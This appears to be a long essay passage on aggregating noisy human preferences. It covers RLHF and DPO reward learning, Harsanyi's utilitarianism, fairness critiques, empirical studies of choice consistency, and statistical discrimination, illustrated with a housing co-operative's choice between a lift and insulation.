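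The same function gave the erratic choosers' expected gaps in the earlier example, but it arises differently here. An aggregator that knows β discounts every erratic answer in advance. A pooled count gives every answer full weight, and an erratic annotator's answers cancel out over many comparisons. With few answers, this difference decides the outcome. The nine erratic choosers who all picked B lost to one clear chooser when the aggregator discounted their answers, but they would win a pooled count by nine to one.

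Pooling also limits how much influence an annotator can gain by being consistent, because the most anyone can do is pick the same response every time. The careless household with a β of 0.2 and a gap of +5 has an average surplus of 0.46 per answer, and a perfectly consistent household has a surplus of 1. If both give the same number of answers, the consistent household can outweigh the careless one by a factor of at most 2.2. This factor has no upper limit when an aggregator fits a separate utility function to each person, as the Moral Machine system does.

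But the same limit means that a pooled count can't show how strongly people feel, even if everyone is equally reliable. Suppose everyone has a β of 1. In one population, everybody prefers A by 0.21. In another, three quarters of the people prefer A by 1 and the remaining quarter prefer B by 4. Annotators pick A 55% of the time in both populations, so anonymous answers can't show which population they came from. The average gap is +0.21 in the first population and −0.25 in the second, so a utilitarian should choose A for the first and B for the second.

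*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. Even with unlimited data, no method can learn how the options rank by average reward from answers that carry no information about who gave them. This holds if there are at least two options and at least two types of user, and choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward gap. The paper's model applies the same choice formula to every type, so the problem is even harder for an aggregator that also has to allow for different values of β.

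More noise doesn't always make matters worse, however. In one of their examples, half of the users are of type A and half are of type B, and they value three responses as follows:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Shirali and colleagues examine direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With enough data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. With a β of 1, DPO ranks response 1 above response 2, although response 2 has the higher average. If β falls to 0.5 for everyone, the order reverses.

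Noise helps here because it makes stronger preferences easier to distinguish. At a β of 1, users with a gap of 5 and users with a gap of 6 answer almost identically, since both pick their favourite more than 99% of the time. When β is lower and choices are noisier, people with larger gaps make noticeably fewer mistakes, and choice probabilities rise almost in proportion to the gap. Noise that affects everyone equally can therefore bring a pooled ranking closer to the utilitarian one. An annotator loses influence by being more erratic than other people, so a high level of shared noise does not reduce any particular person's influence.

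Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much welfare pooling can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 5 means that the method may deliver only a fifth of the welfare that was available. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If each person answers one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

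(β/2) / tanh(β/2)

which gives these values:

| β | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.003 |
| 1 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 |

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this minimum by looking for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. When β is large, ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, which is twice the minimum. If developers also keep the trained model close to its starting point, as they usually do, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

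The proof of the minimum uses a small group of people with strong preferences. Suppose β is 10 and 4.8% of the population has a utility of 1 for one special option and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special option and 0.01 for each of the others. Every comparison then splits evenly on average, so the pooled answers don't show which option is special. Yet the special option's average utility is 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other option. An aggregator that picks at random from a long list will almost certainly miss it.

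Gölz and colleagues don't consider people with different values of β, but we can extend their example. Suppose that the people who want the special option have a β of 0.2, while everyone else still has a β of 10. The comparisons then split evenly when a third of the population wants the special option. Its average utility is 0.33, against 0.007 for any other option, so the aggregator can lose a factor of 50 in average utility instead of 5. If everyone had a β of 0.2, the aggregator would lose almost nothing. Most of the loss occurs because the people with strong preferences answer erratically while everyone else answers carefully.

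The authors note that an aggregator with many repeated answers from a single user could recover that user's utilities up to a constant and choose perfectly. This holds in their model because β is the same for everyone. If β varies between people, repeated answers reveal each person's utilities only on a separate, unknown scale.

Shirali and colleagues propose two ways of using information about annotators. If the aggregator knows only which pairs of answers came from the same person, it can estimate how widely people's gaps vary and partly correct DPO for this. If one representative of every type answers every comparison, a full correction is possible. The method keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree and counts how often they agree on A and how often on B. Under the choice formula with β = 1, the ratio of these two numbers is

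(unanimous answers for A) / (unanimous answers for B) = exp(sum of everyone's gaps)

so the ratio is greater than 1 exactly when the utilitarian sum favours A. It may seem wasteful to throw away every comparison on which people disagree, but Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training objective of this kind that reliably finds the best policy has to do so. They tested the method on a language model with three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. The resulting reward model agreed with the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary reward model trained on anonymous answers.

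When people have different values of β, the same derivation yields the sum of everyone's β × gap. If the careless household (β of 0.2, gap of +5) and the careful one (β of 1, gap of −2) answer together many times, they agree on the insulation 2.7 times as often as on the lift, although the lift is better by 3 in total. The careless household loses the same amount of influence as it does when the board fits a separate gap to each household and assumes equal noise. Shirali and colleagues write that weighing people unequally would need a strong justification, yet their method weighs people unequally whenever they differ in reliability.

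### Letting β vary between annotators

If the faulty assumption is that all annotators' choices are equally noisy, the obvious remedy is to estimate each annotator's β. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) develop a method for this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. In their model, an annotator's rationality depends on background information such as age or gender, and the probability of a choice depends on that rationality multiplied by the reward gap between the two responses.

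They point out that the two factors can't be told apart without a further restriction, so they fix part of the rationality function in advance. For instance, rationality might equal 1 + c × expertise, where the method estimates c from the data and the fixed 1 sets the scale.

This restriction is enough to tell carelessness from indifference only because the method also assumes that all annotators share one reward function. Under that assumption, nobody cares more than anybody else, so any difference in consistency must come from reliability. Noothigattu and colleagues instead assume that everyone is equally reliable, so in their model any difference in consistency comes from the strength of people's preferences. Choices alone can't show which assumption is right.

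Under Liu and colleagues' model, erratic annotators lose influence. Each time the algorithm updates the reward function, it multiplies the effect of an answer by the annotator's rationality. At the start of training, an answer from someone with a rationality of 0.2 therefore counts for a fifth as much as an answer from someone with a rationality of 1. This is sensible when annotators are all trying to report the same fact, because a less reliable witness should count for less. When they want different things, it can make the result worse, as the careless and the careful household show. The table assumes that both answer the same large number of questions:

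| What the board estimates | Estimated average gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A separate gap for each household, with β = 1 for both | −0.5 | Insulation |
| A separate gap for each household, with the correct β for each | +1.5 | Lift |
| One shared gap, with β = 1 for both | −0.3 | Insulation |
| One shared gap, with the correct β for each | −1.5 | Insulation |

The true average gap is +1.5. Knowing the correct values of β helps the board when it estimates a separate gap for each household, because it can infer from the careless household's low β that the household must care a lot to choose the lift as often as it does. When the board estimates one gap for both households, knowing β makes its estimate less accurate than ignoring differences in reliability would, because the board treats the careless household's answers as poor evidence.

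People who simply disagree with the majority can fare even worse. Liu and colleagues allow rationality to be negative for annotators who tend to pick the response with the lower reward. The algorithm then counts these annotators' answers in reverse. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer A by 1, and the other 20% prefer B by 1 and differ from the majority in some recorded feature, such as age. A shared reward gap of +1 in favor of A, with a rationality of 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, fits these data perfectly, so the algorithm treats each minority choice of B as evidence for A.

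Horter and colleagues adjust β for individual answers instead of for people. They want to reduce the influence of cognitive biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that an annotator's chosen answer reflects such a bias. The new value of β is

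β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 10, for example, an answer with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and an answer with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and hardly affects the reward model. An annotator who often falls for such biases therefore loses influence, but only on the answers that the judge flags. Someone who avoids the mistake keeps their influence on that question, even if it misleads most other people.

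To test the method, Horter and colleagues built training data from questions designed to provoke biased answers, with the biased answer winning three times out of four. They report that models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. Because these questions have a better and a worse answer, it is reasonable to assume that all annotators are aiming at the same thing. Even so, the judge's ratings were systematically in the wrong direction for some biases, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the ratings. Nobody could supply such labels for a choice between a lift and insulation without already knowing what each household wants.

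## Whether lost influence is lost moral weight

If a board wrongly assumes that everyone is equally reliable, it treats a careless household's welfare as if it mattered less. Averaging correctly over what people might want avoids this mistake, but the people the board understands least still lose out. Whether they have a complaint depends on what they have lost.

A person's moral weight is the number by which the aggregator multiplies their welfare when computing the total. Their influence is how far evidence about their preferences changes the choice. Their expected gain is how much better the chosen option is for them than the rejected one, on average. The two people with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both had a moral weight of 1, but the first gained 0.72 per decision and the second 0.08.

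People's influence on a decision can also differ from how much they gain from it. A tenant who never returns a form has no influence, but if she always wants what a neighbour with well-understood preferences wants, she gains as much as the neighbour does. A household that misreads the form and ticks the wrong box every time has influence, but that influence makes it worse off.

To see how low influence differs from low moral weight, imagine two boards that both enter +0.8 for a newcomer in the choice between the lift and the insulation. The first board is 60% sure that the newcomer's gap is +4 and thinks it is otherwise −4. The second knows that the gap is +4 and multiplies it by 0.2, because it cares less about newcomers. The two boards make the same choice here, but they behave differently elsewhere:

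| What happens | Board that is unsure | Board that cares less |
|---|---|---|
| One tick for the lift | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| A surplus of seven ticks for the lift | +3.6 | +0.8 |
| A project that would certainly cost the newcomer 45 | −45 | −9 |

The newcomers in the co-operative face the first kind of board. They have lost influence and expected gain but kept their moral weight. This leaves open whether equal moral weight is enough to answer their complaint.

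### Harsanyi's defence of the total

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its premises, which concern lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities:

1. Each person's preferences fit expected utility theory. That is, some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.
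2. The aggregator's own ranking of the lotteries fits expected utility theory as well.
3. The aggregator respects the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregator. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the aggregator prefers the first.

It follows that the aggregator ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

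W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where each weight a is positive and b is a constant.

In outline, the proof starts from the first half of the Pareto principle, which says that two lotteries are equally good if they give everyone the same expected utilities. W can therefore depend only on those expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values in the two lotteries, and by the second premise so is W. Other odds give the corresponding weighted average. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the second half of the Pareto principle lets us choose positive weights.

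The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights, but the argument about lost influence assumes that they are equal. Doubling all the numbers in one person's utility function halves that person's weight without changing their preferences. Harsanyi proposed choosing everyone's scale so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that nothing in the premises justifies this. Equal moral weight therefore requires a separate judgement about how to compare people.

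The economist Amartya Sen also questioned whether a utility function based on choices between gambles measures welfare. Suppose someone prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Their utility function then rises more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. This describes their attitude to risk, and it needn't mean that the first $500 adds more to their welfare than the second. Mongin and Pivato think critics sometimes overstate this point, because showing that such a function might fail to measure welfare doesn't show that it does fail.

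A more pressing gap for the board is that Harsanyi's theorem takes everyone's utility function as given, while the board is unsure which functions are right. To justify its table, the board has to average over a newcomer's unknown tastes as it would over any other unknown fact, and keep the weights and scales the same whichever tastes turn out to be real. Mongin and Pivato describe extensions of the theorem that meet the second requirement by making the weights independent of people's particular utility functions.

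The Pareto principle also changes its meaning, because the board respects unanimity only among its estimates of what people want. Suppose that only two newcomers are affected and both want the lift. Each has a 40% chance of ticking the wrong box, so 16% of the time both tick the insulation, and the board installs something that nobody wanted. No sensible rule that relied on the same two ticks would have done better, but the principle was attractive because it respected what people actually want.

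The board can't fix this by adopting people's own beliefs. Mongin proved that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, but rank at least one pair of options the same way, no aggregator can maximize expected utility, respect every unanimous preference and give both people positive weight. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, extends the problem to people who hold their beliefs less firmly. Somebody still gets a weight of zero unless there is at least one probability distribution that they all regard as most plausible. These results concern beliefs about events and apply to unknown tastes only by analogy, but they explain why defenders have the aggregator use its own single set of probabilities.

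Another of Harsanyi's arguments fits unknown tastes better. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. We can add the board's uncertainty to this lottery. The observer has three chances in five of being a newcomer, and each newcomer has a 60% chance of a gap of +4 and a 40% chance of a gap of −4. The observer's expected gap is −0.96, which is the board's total of −4.8 divided by five, so the observer chooses insulation too.

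This argument requires the observer to compare life with one person's tastes to life with another's, which takes empathy. Mongin and Pivato object that some of a person's tastes may be inaccessible to the observer. This is a serious difficulty here because the board can't determine the tastes of the people in question. It is also unclear who is judging once observers have set aside all their own preferences.

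If we accept these steps, the defence is strong. The board has no favourites, since it would count a newcomer's +4 in full if it knew about it, and would discount a long-standing household with a single tick on file in the same way as a newcomer. Someone with an equal chance of being either member of the 0.9/0.1 pair would expect to gain 0.40 per decision, and no other rule using the same evidence would give them more. Even an aggregator that counted only the welfare of the person with a reliability of 0.1 could gain them only 0.25 per decision, so most of that person's shortfall comes from ignorance of their preferences and not from losing out to the other person.

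### When the same people keep losing

The defence is most convincing for a single decision, where the person with a reliability of 0.1 does better than the other person 31% of the time. But if the aggregator makes 25 decisions for the same pair, with fresh preferences each time, the chance that the poorly understood person comes out ahead overall is below 1%.

People often accept losing one decision because they expect to win others. That is reasonable for two people with equal reliabilities, whose gains tend towards the same average. The poorly understood person can't expect gains to even out, since repetition makes their disadvantage more certain. The aggregator can predict from the reliabilities alone that one person will gain about 72 over a hundred decisions and the other about 8, even though it can't tell which decisions went against the second person. That person can therefore object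 to the policy while granting that every choice had the higher expected total.

This complaint assumes that fairness matters in addition to total welfare. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that it does. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) gives a version of his argument in which a prize is worth 4 to Ann and 4 to Bob. Under one plan, Ann gets the prize. Under the other, a coin toss decides who gets it. The expected total is 4 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives Bob a fair chance.

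Harsanyi replied that the aggregator should meet ordinary standards of rationality, which include maximizing expected utility. Sen answered that this begs the question, since the example is meant to test whether those standards are right. Harsanyi also argued that Bob already had a fair chance in the "great lottery of life" that determined who would be Ann and who would be Bob. Later critics have questioned whether we should judge a lottery over who we are the same way as a lottery over what happens to us.

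The philosopher John Broome instead suggested that, if it is bad for Bob never to have had a chance, we can include that harm in his utility. Tossing the coin then gives the higher total. Fleurbaey agrees that Diamond's criticism fails once the utilities include everything relevant. To use this approach, an aggregator would have to count lack of influence as a harm in itself. The board's figures leave this harm out because they measure only how much each household wants the lift or the insulation.

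Diamond's coin would give little help to people whom the aggregator understands poorly, because close results are rare. In the vote that one clear chooser won against nine erratic ones, A led by 0.008, so tossing a coin between A and B would have lowered expected welfare by only 0.004. But if preferences are independent, all nine erratic choosers oppose the clear chooser in only one of every 512 decisions, on average. If eight oppose and one agrees, the clear chooser's option already leads by 0.21.

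For the pair with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, tossing a coin to choose between the options would be worse for both people, because neither would gain anything on average. Tossing a coin to choose whose evidence to follow would raise the poorly understood person's gain per decision from 0.08 to 0.13 and lower the other person's from 0.72 to 0.38. One person would lose about seven units for every unit the other gained, which is a large loss for so small a gain, even to someone who cares about equality.

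Egalitarians also disagree about what they want to equalize. Mongin and Pivato describe an example from Adler and Sanchirico in which one plan leaves Ann with 3 and Bob with 1 for certain, while another gives 4 to the winner of a coin toss between them and 0 to the loser. An ex ante egalitarian compares people's prospects before the toss and prefers the second plan, because both expect 2. An ex post egalitarian compares final outcomes and prefers the first, because Ann and Bob end up 2 apart rather than 4.

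Ex ante and ex post egalitarianism each have an awkward consequence. Fleurbaey imagines a climate change that will badly hurt either the tropics or the extreme latitudes and benefit the other, but nobody knows which. If each person's expected welfare stays the same, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless, although it is certain to make the distribution of welfare much worse. An ex post egalitarian who applies a standard inequality-averse formula is too cautious about risks that everyone shares equally, and may overrule people who all want to take them.

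Ex ante and ex post egalitarians disagree about a single choice between the lift and the insulation. An ex ante egalitarian objects because the newcomers' prospects are worse than those of the long-standing households. An ex post egalitarian doesn't mind who loses if one person must lose and both care equally. After a hundred decisions, the unequal prospects have produced an unequal result of about 72 to 8, so both object. The complaint is therefore much stronger for a series of decisions than for one.

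This still doesn't mean that the aggregator should choose differently. Fleurbaey proposes a criterion intended to avoid both awkward consequences. For each way things might turn out, it finds the level of welfare that, if everybody had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, and then averages these levels. One version finds each level by averaging the square roots of people's utilities and squaring the result, which penalizes inequality. Suppose both members of the pair start at 100 and face a hundred decisions. Maximizing the expected total leaves them with about 172 and 108 and scores 138. Tossing a coin for whose evidence to follow leaves them with about 138 and 113 and scores 125. Maximizing the total scores higher even on this inequality-averse criterion, because sharing out influence leaves so much of what the aggregator knows unused.

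The complaint has more force against an aggregator that could have learned more. Not knowing what someone wanted is a good excuse for the board's first decision, but a weaker one if the board keeps surveying the same two households for a hundred decisions.

### Are unreliable choosers like unreliable experts?

A defender might add that we discount unreliable sources all the time. Suppose two surveyors estimate the cost of the lift, and their errors have variances of 1 and 9. The most accurate combination gives the first estimate a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. Its error has a variance of 0.9, compared with 2.5 if the estimates are weighted equally. The second surveyor has no reason to feel cheated, because everyone involved wants an accurate figure.

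The two people with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 differ from the two surveyors in who bears the loss when the aggregator ignores the weaker source. Without the second surveyor, the variance of the estimate rises from 0.9 to 1, and everyone who relies on the estimate shares this small loss. Without the second person's answers, that person's expected gain falls from 0.08 to zero, while the other person's rises from 0.72 to 0.76. The cases differ because both surveyors are estimating the same fact, whereas each person's answers give information only about their own utility gap.

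Mongin and Pivato draw the same distinction between beliefs and utilities. An observer can dispute a person's probabilities by pointing to evidence, but utilities are "neither correct nor incorrect". The mathematics also differs. When people differ only in their probabilities, the aggregator's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The weights must add up to 1, so raising one person's weight means lowering someone else's. When people differ only in their utilities, the aggregator adds the utilities up, and nobody's multiplier has to fall because another person's answers are more accurate.

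The comparison does support one step of the board's calculation. A household's tick is a kind of testimony about that household's own gap, and the board should rely on it less when estimating that gap if it is unreliable. But this justifies only the estimate. The long-standing households get their way because the board has no better estimates of what the others want, and the accuracy of their ticks doesn't entitle them to decide for the others.

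Some disagreements, however, are about facts. If all five households cared only about their heating bills, each tick would be a guess about which project saves more money. The board should then give more weight to households that have guessed well in the past, and the newcomers would benefit from this. In practice, a tick often mixes a guess about the facts with a preference, and the board can't weight one without weighting the other. Liu, Lu and Sun's method treats every disagreement as if it were about facts.

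### Who answers inconsistently

If inconsistency were spread evenly over the population, discounting it would harm individuals but no particular group. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested whether it is evenly spread, using 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices online, each time dividing points between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one choice to the next.

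The researchers looked for contradictions, such as choosing X when Y would have cost less and later choosing Y when X would have cost less. A participant's consistency score measures how far the researchers had to shrink the budgets before all the contradictions disappeared. A score of 1 means the budgets didn't have to shrink. The average score was 0.881, a reduction of about 12%.

Some groups scored lower than others, even after the researchers adjusted for the remaining characteristics:

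| Group | Compared with | Difference in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €2,500 a month | €5,000 or more | −3.3 |
| Low education | High education | −2.6 |
| Women | Men | −2.4 |
| Aged 65 or over | Under 35 | −5.1 |

These differences are modest, roughly a fifth to two fifths of the standard deviation of scores, which the paper's wealth estimates imply is about 0.13. All the recorded characteristics together explain only about 7% of the variation in scores. Most of the people whom an aggregator would discount for inconsistency are therefore inconsistent for reasons other than their age, sex, income or schooling.

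Wealth has a clearer link to consistency. Choi and colleagues compared the score of the person in charge of each household's finances with the household's wealth, adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth. Further adjustments for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness made little difference. The researchers take this as evidence that the score measures an ability to make good decisions, but the correlation could also arise because wealth, or something that comes with it, makes people more consistent.

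An aggregator that discounted people for this kind of inconsistency would therefore tend to give richer households more influence. It could also bias decisions. If older residents are more likely to need a lift and also answer less consistently, the board will underestimate support for a lift.

People who leave no answers have a reliability of zero, unless the aggregator has other evidence about them. The groups that answer least consistently aren't always the ones most likely to be missing. In the Dutch experiment, about 27% of the over-65s who logged in quit before the end, compared with 3% of the under-35s. But a much larger share of the under-35s never logged in, so 51% of the over-65s recruited completed the experiment, compared with 46% of the under-35s.

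The consistency score is also an imperfect guide to the β in the choice formula. Someone who puts every point into the same account every time gets a perfect score, even though this often means buying the more expensive account for no benefit. Another experiment gave the researchers an estimate of how often each of 624 participants chose at random, which is closer to what β measures. The correlation between this estimate and the consistency score was only 0.178, so two aggregators using these two measures of reliability would often discount different people.

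Other experiments reproduce only part of the pattern. In *For Love or Reward?*, people divided money with their parents or with strangers. With strangers, 97% of men and 87% of women made perfectly consistent choices. Age and education made no difference to consistency.

The complaint about repeated losses also requires the same people to be hard to understand each time. If the members of the pair swapped reliabilities at random for each decision, each would gain 0.40 on average, and neither could complain of a pattern. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how far consistency carries over from one setting to another. It uses two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, along with 22 choices the same people made between two accounts, much like the Dutch ones.

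People's scores in the supermarket and in the experiment were uncorrelated, on all four measures of consistency that the researchers tried. They found more stability within each setting:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Supermarket purchases and the experiment | Close to 0 |
| Choices about risk, sharing and food, all in an experiment (302 other customers) | 0.25 to 0.41 |
| Different periods in the supermarket | 0.11 to 0.19 |
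| Different kinds of food in the supermarket | −0.05 to 0.17 |

Some of the apparent instability comes from how the researchers measured consistency. They had to reconstruct each shopper's monthly budget from receipts, and correlations within the supermarket rose when they made stronger assumptions about the form of preferences. Shoppers' tastes also changed with the seasons, shifting towards vegetables in spring. A test that assumes fixed preferences treats such a change as a contradiction, and an aggregator that made the same assumption would give people less influence because their tastes had changed.

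The differences between Dutch groups also didn't reappear clearly. Income, education and age didn't significantly predict consistency scores in either setting. In the supermarket, people who shopped more often were more consistent, perhaps because they had more practice. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency is a set of separate skills rather than one general trait.

This is a reason to worry less that one group of people will lose influence over every kind of decision, but it is less reassuring within a single institution. The correlations of 0.25 to 0.41 came from tasks that looked alike on the screen, so a board that keeps sending out the same kind of form may well keep discounting many of the same households. If it also uses its estimates of their reliability for a different kind of decision, it may discount them for mistakes they wouldn't make there.

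## What the aggregator assumes about a person it does not know

The argument that uncertainty reduces a person's influence assumed that the aggregator starts from even odds about everyone, but most aggregators know more than that. If seven in ten households in similar buildings wanted a lift, the board has some reason to think a newcomer wants one too, even before the newcomer ticks a box.

Suppose that gaps in the population follow a normal distribution around some average, and that answers are noisy in the same way as before. The best estimate of one person's gap is then

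expected gap = (1 − r) × population average + r × observed average

The earlier formula is the special case in which the population average is zero. Wainer (2000) calls the general formula Kelley's equation and describes its use in testing, where the best estimate of an examinee's true score lies between their observed score and their group's average. The aggregator likewise treats a person it barely knows as an average person, and as indifferent only if the average person is indifferent.

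Say the population average is +0.5 in favour of the lift, with a variance of 1, and one household's answers average −1, in favour of insulation:

| Reliability | Part from the population | Part from the answers | Expected gap | Chance that the household wants the lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.05 | −0.9 | −0.85 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 36% |
| 0.1 | +0.45 | −0.1 | +0.35 | 64% |

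In the last row, the household has asked for insulation, but the board adds it to the total for the lift. About 69% of households in this population want the lift, and the household's answer is so noisy that it lowers the board's estimate for this household only to 64%. The household may know that it wants insulation, and if so, it would have been better off counted as zero.

Using the population average for a person helps them only if they share the common taste. Suppose the board is choosing for a single household, which has returned no form. If the board counts its preference as zero and tosses a coin, the household gains nothing on average. If the board counts it as +0.5 and builds the lift, the average gain is 0.5. This averages over the 69% of households that want the lift, which gain 1.01 each, and the 31% that don't, which lose 0.64 each.

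Households with unusual tastes can correct the board's estimate, but it starts on the wrong side of zero. If a household's true gap is −1, the estimate is on the right side, on average, only once its reliability exceeds one third, which takes five answers when the noise variance is 9. A household with a milder dislike of the lift, a gap of −0.25, needs 19 answers. Under a prior symmetric around zero, one answer would be enough, on average, to put the estimate on the right side.

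Using the population average can also change which option wins. Ten silent households now add +5 to the sum instead of nothing, which may be enough to outweigh a few well-understood households that want insulation. The silent households' own preferences still have no influence on the result, because the +5 comes from what the board learned about other people.

Those other people may well be the ones with long records. Suppose the co-operative's board starts from its old surveys, in which 80% of households preferred insulation, when it estimates what the three newcomers want. After one tick for the lift, a newcomer's chance of wanting it rises from 20% to only 27%, which gives an expected gap of −1.8. Although all three newcomers have now ticked the lift, together they count for −5.5, in favour of insulation. Each would need four more ticks for the lift than for insulation before the board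 counted them as favouring the lift. This is sensible if the newcomers resemble the households in the old surveys. But if the newcomers have pushchairs and the old residents are childless, the well-understood households influence the decision twice, through their own preferences and through the board's prior about the newcomers.

### Treating people as typical of their group

A careful board would use the average of a narrower group, perhaps families with small children or households on the top floor. This makes its estimates more accurate if it has the averages right. It also means that two households that gave identical answers count differently because they belong to different groups. Economists have studied this practice in the job market for decades.

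In the standard model, from the economist Edmund Phelps's *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), employers have no hostility towards any group but can't observe how good an applicant will be. They see the applicant's race or sex and a test score, which equals true ability plus random error. Phelps compares them to a traveller in a strange town who always eats outside the hotel without checking the menu. This rule discriminates against the hotel, but it is rational if investigating restaurants takes enough effort and the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time.

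Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's estimate in the same form as Kelley's equation, weighting the test score by its reliability. Suppose employers believe that one group averages 100 and another 90, and one applicant from each group scores 110. Their estimates are 105 and 100 if the test's reliability is 0.5, and 109 and 108 if it is 0.9. A more reliable test reduces the penalty for belonging to the second group, much as more answers reduce the influence of the population average on the estimate for an unusual household.

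Groups can also differ in how accurately the test measures them. Suppose both groups average 100, but the test's reliability is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Applicants who score 120 are estimated at 116 in the first group and 110 in the second, while those who score 80 are estimated at 84 and 90. The lower reliability raises estimates for low scorers as much as it reduces them for high scorers, so both groups receive the same average wage if employers pay according to these estimates. Aigner and Cain see no discrimination between groups in this case. Individuals with equal ability still receive unequal pay, which Aigner and Cain regard as inevitable whenever employers lack perfect information.

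Their defence doesn't apply to the board. Every job applicant wants a high estimate, so pulling a group's estimates towards the average helps some of its members and hurts others. Households want the estimate of their gap to be on the correct side of zero and large enough to matter, so pulling it towards zero hurts both those who want the lift and those who want insulation. In the pair with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the board's estimates correctly averaged zero for both people, yet one person gained nine times as much as the other.

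Hiring is more like the board's decision when an employer takes only applicants above some cut-off. Suppose ability in both groups has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the employer hires everyone with an estimate above 110. About 16% of each group has ability above 110. The employer hires 13% of the group with a reliability of 0.8 but only 8% of the group with a reliability of 0.5, because the second group's estimates stay closer to 100. In the board's decision, the other households' gaps act as the cut-off, and a household whose estimate always stays close to the average rarely exceeds it.

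Aigner and Cain also doubt that employers could keep misjudging a group's average, since competitors with more accurate beliefs would drive them out of business. A housing board has no competitors, so it can keep believing for years that newcomers want what existing residents want. Phelps argues that even accurate beliefs don't settle the moral question, because discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

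### Dividing money among strangers

In some decisions, a person whose preferences are unknown loses nothing relative to others. The economist Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that ignorance about people is a reason to treat them equally. He considered how to divide a fixed sum of money among people who get different amounts of welfare from it, when nobody can tell who gets more. Meade (1945), reviewing the book in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called his proof interesting and elegant.

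If the aggregator starts from equal shares and moves some money from one person to another, the recipient is as likely to be the one who gets more out of money as the one who gets less. But each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before, so the expected loss from the move is larger than the expected gain.

Amartya Sen generalized the result in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution* (1973). Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, states the four assumptions of Sen's version:

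1. The sum to divide is fixed. (Lerner accepted that in practice unequal rewards may encourage people to produce more.)
2. Social welfare rises with each person's utility, doesn't depend on who has which utility, and is concave, meaning that its value at the average of two situations is never lower than the average of its values in the two. A plain total qualifies, and so do some rules that favour the worse off.
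3. Each person's utility is a concave function of their income, so an extra dollar never adds more than the previous one did.
4. Each utility function is as likely to belong to any one person as to any other.

Equal division then maximizes expected social welfare. The shares in any unequal division can be matched to the utility functions in different ways. By the fourth assumption, all these matchings are equally likely, so expected welfare is the average of welfare across them. Averaging each person's share across the matchings gives everyone the same share. Since welfare is concave, it is at least as high at this equal division as its average over the matchings.

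Uncertainty can leave a person's share unchanged. For example, two people divide $100, and each gets a utility of a√y from y dollars. The aggregator knows that the first person has an a of 2. It thinks the second is equally likely to have an a of 1 or 3. This case falls outside the fourth assumption but works in a similar way. The second person's expected utility from y dollars is (√y + 3√y)/2 = 2√y, the same as the first person's, so each gets $50 and has an expected utility of 14.1.

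With utilities of this form, the best shares are proportional to the square of each person's expected a, as long as it isn't negative. The first person has an a of 2 throughout this table:

| What the aggregator knows about the second person | Second person's share | First person's share |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | $20 | $80 |
| a = 3 | $69 | $31 |
| a = 1 or 3, equally likely | $50 | $50 |
| a = −2 or +2, equally likely | $0 | $100 |

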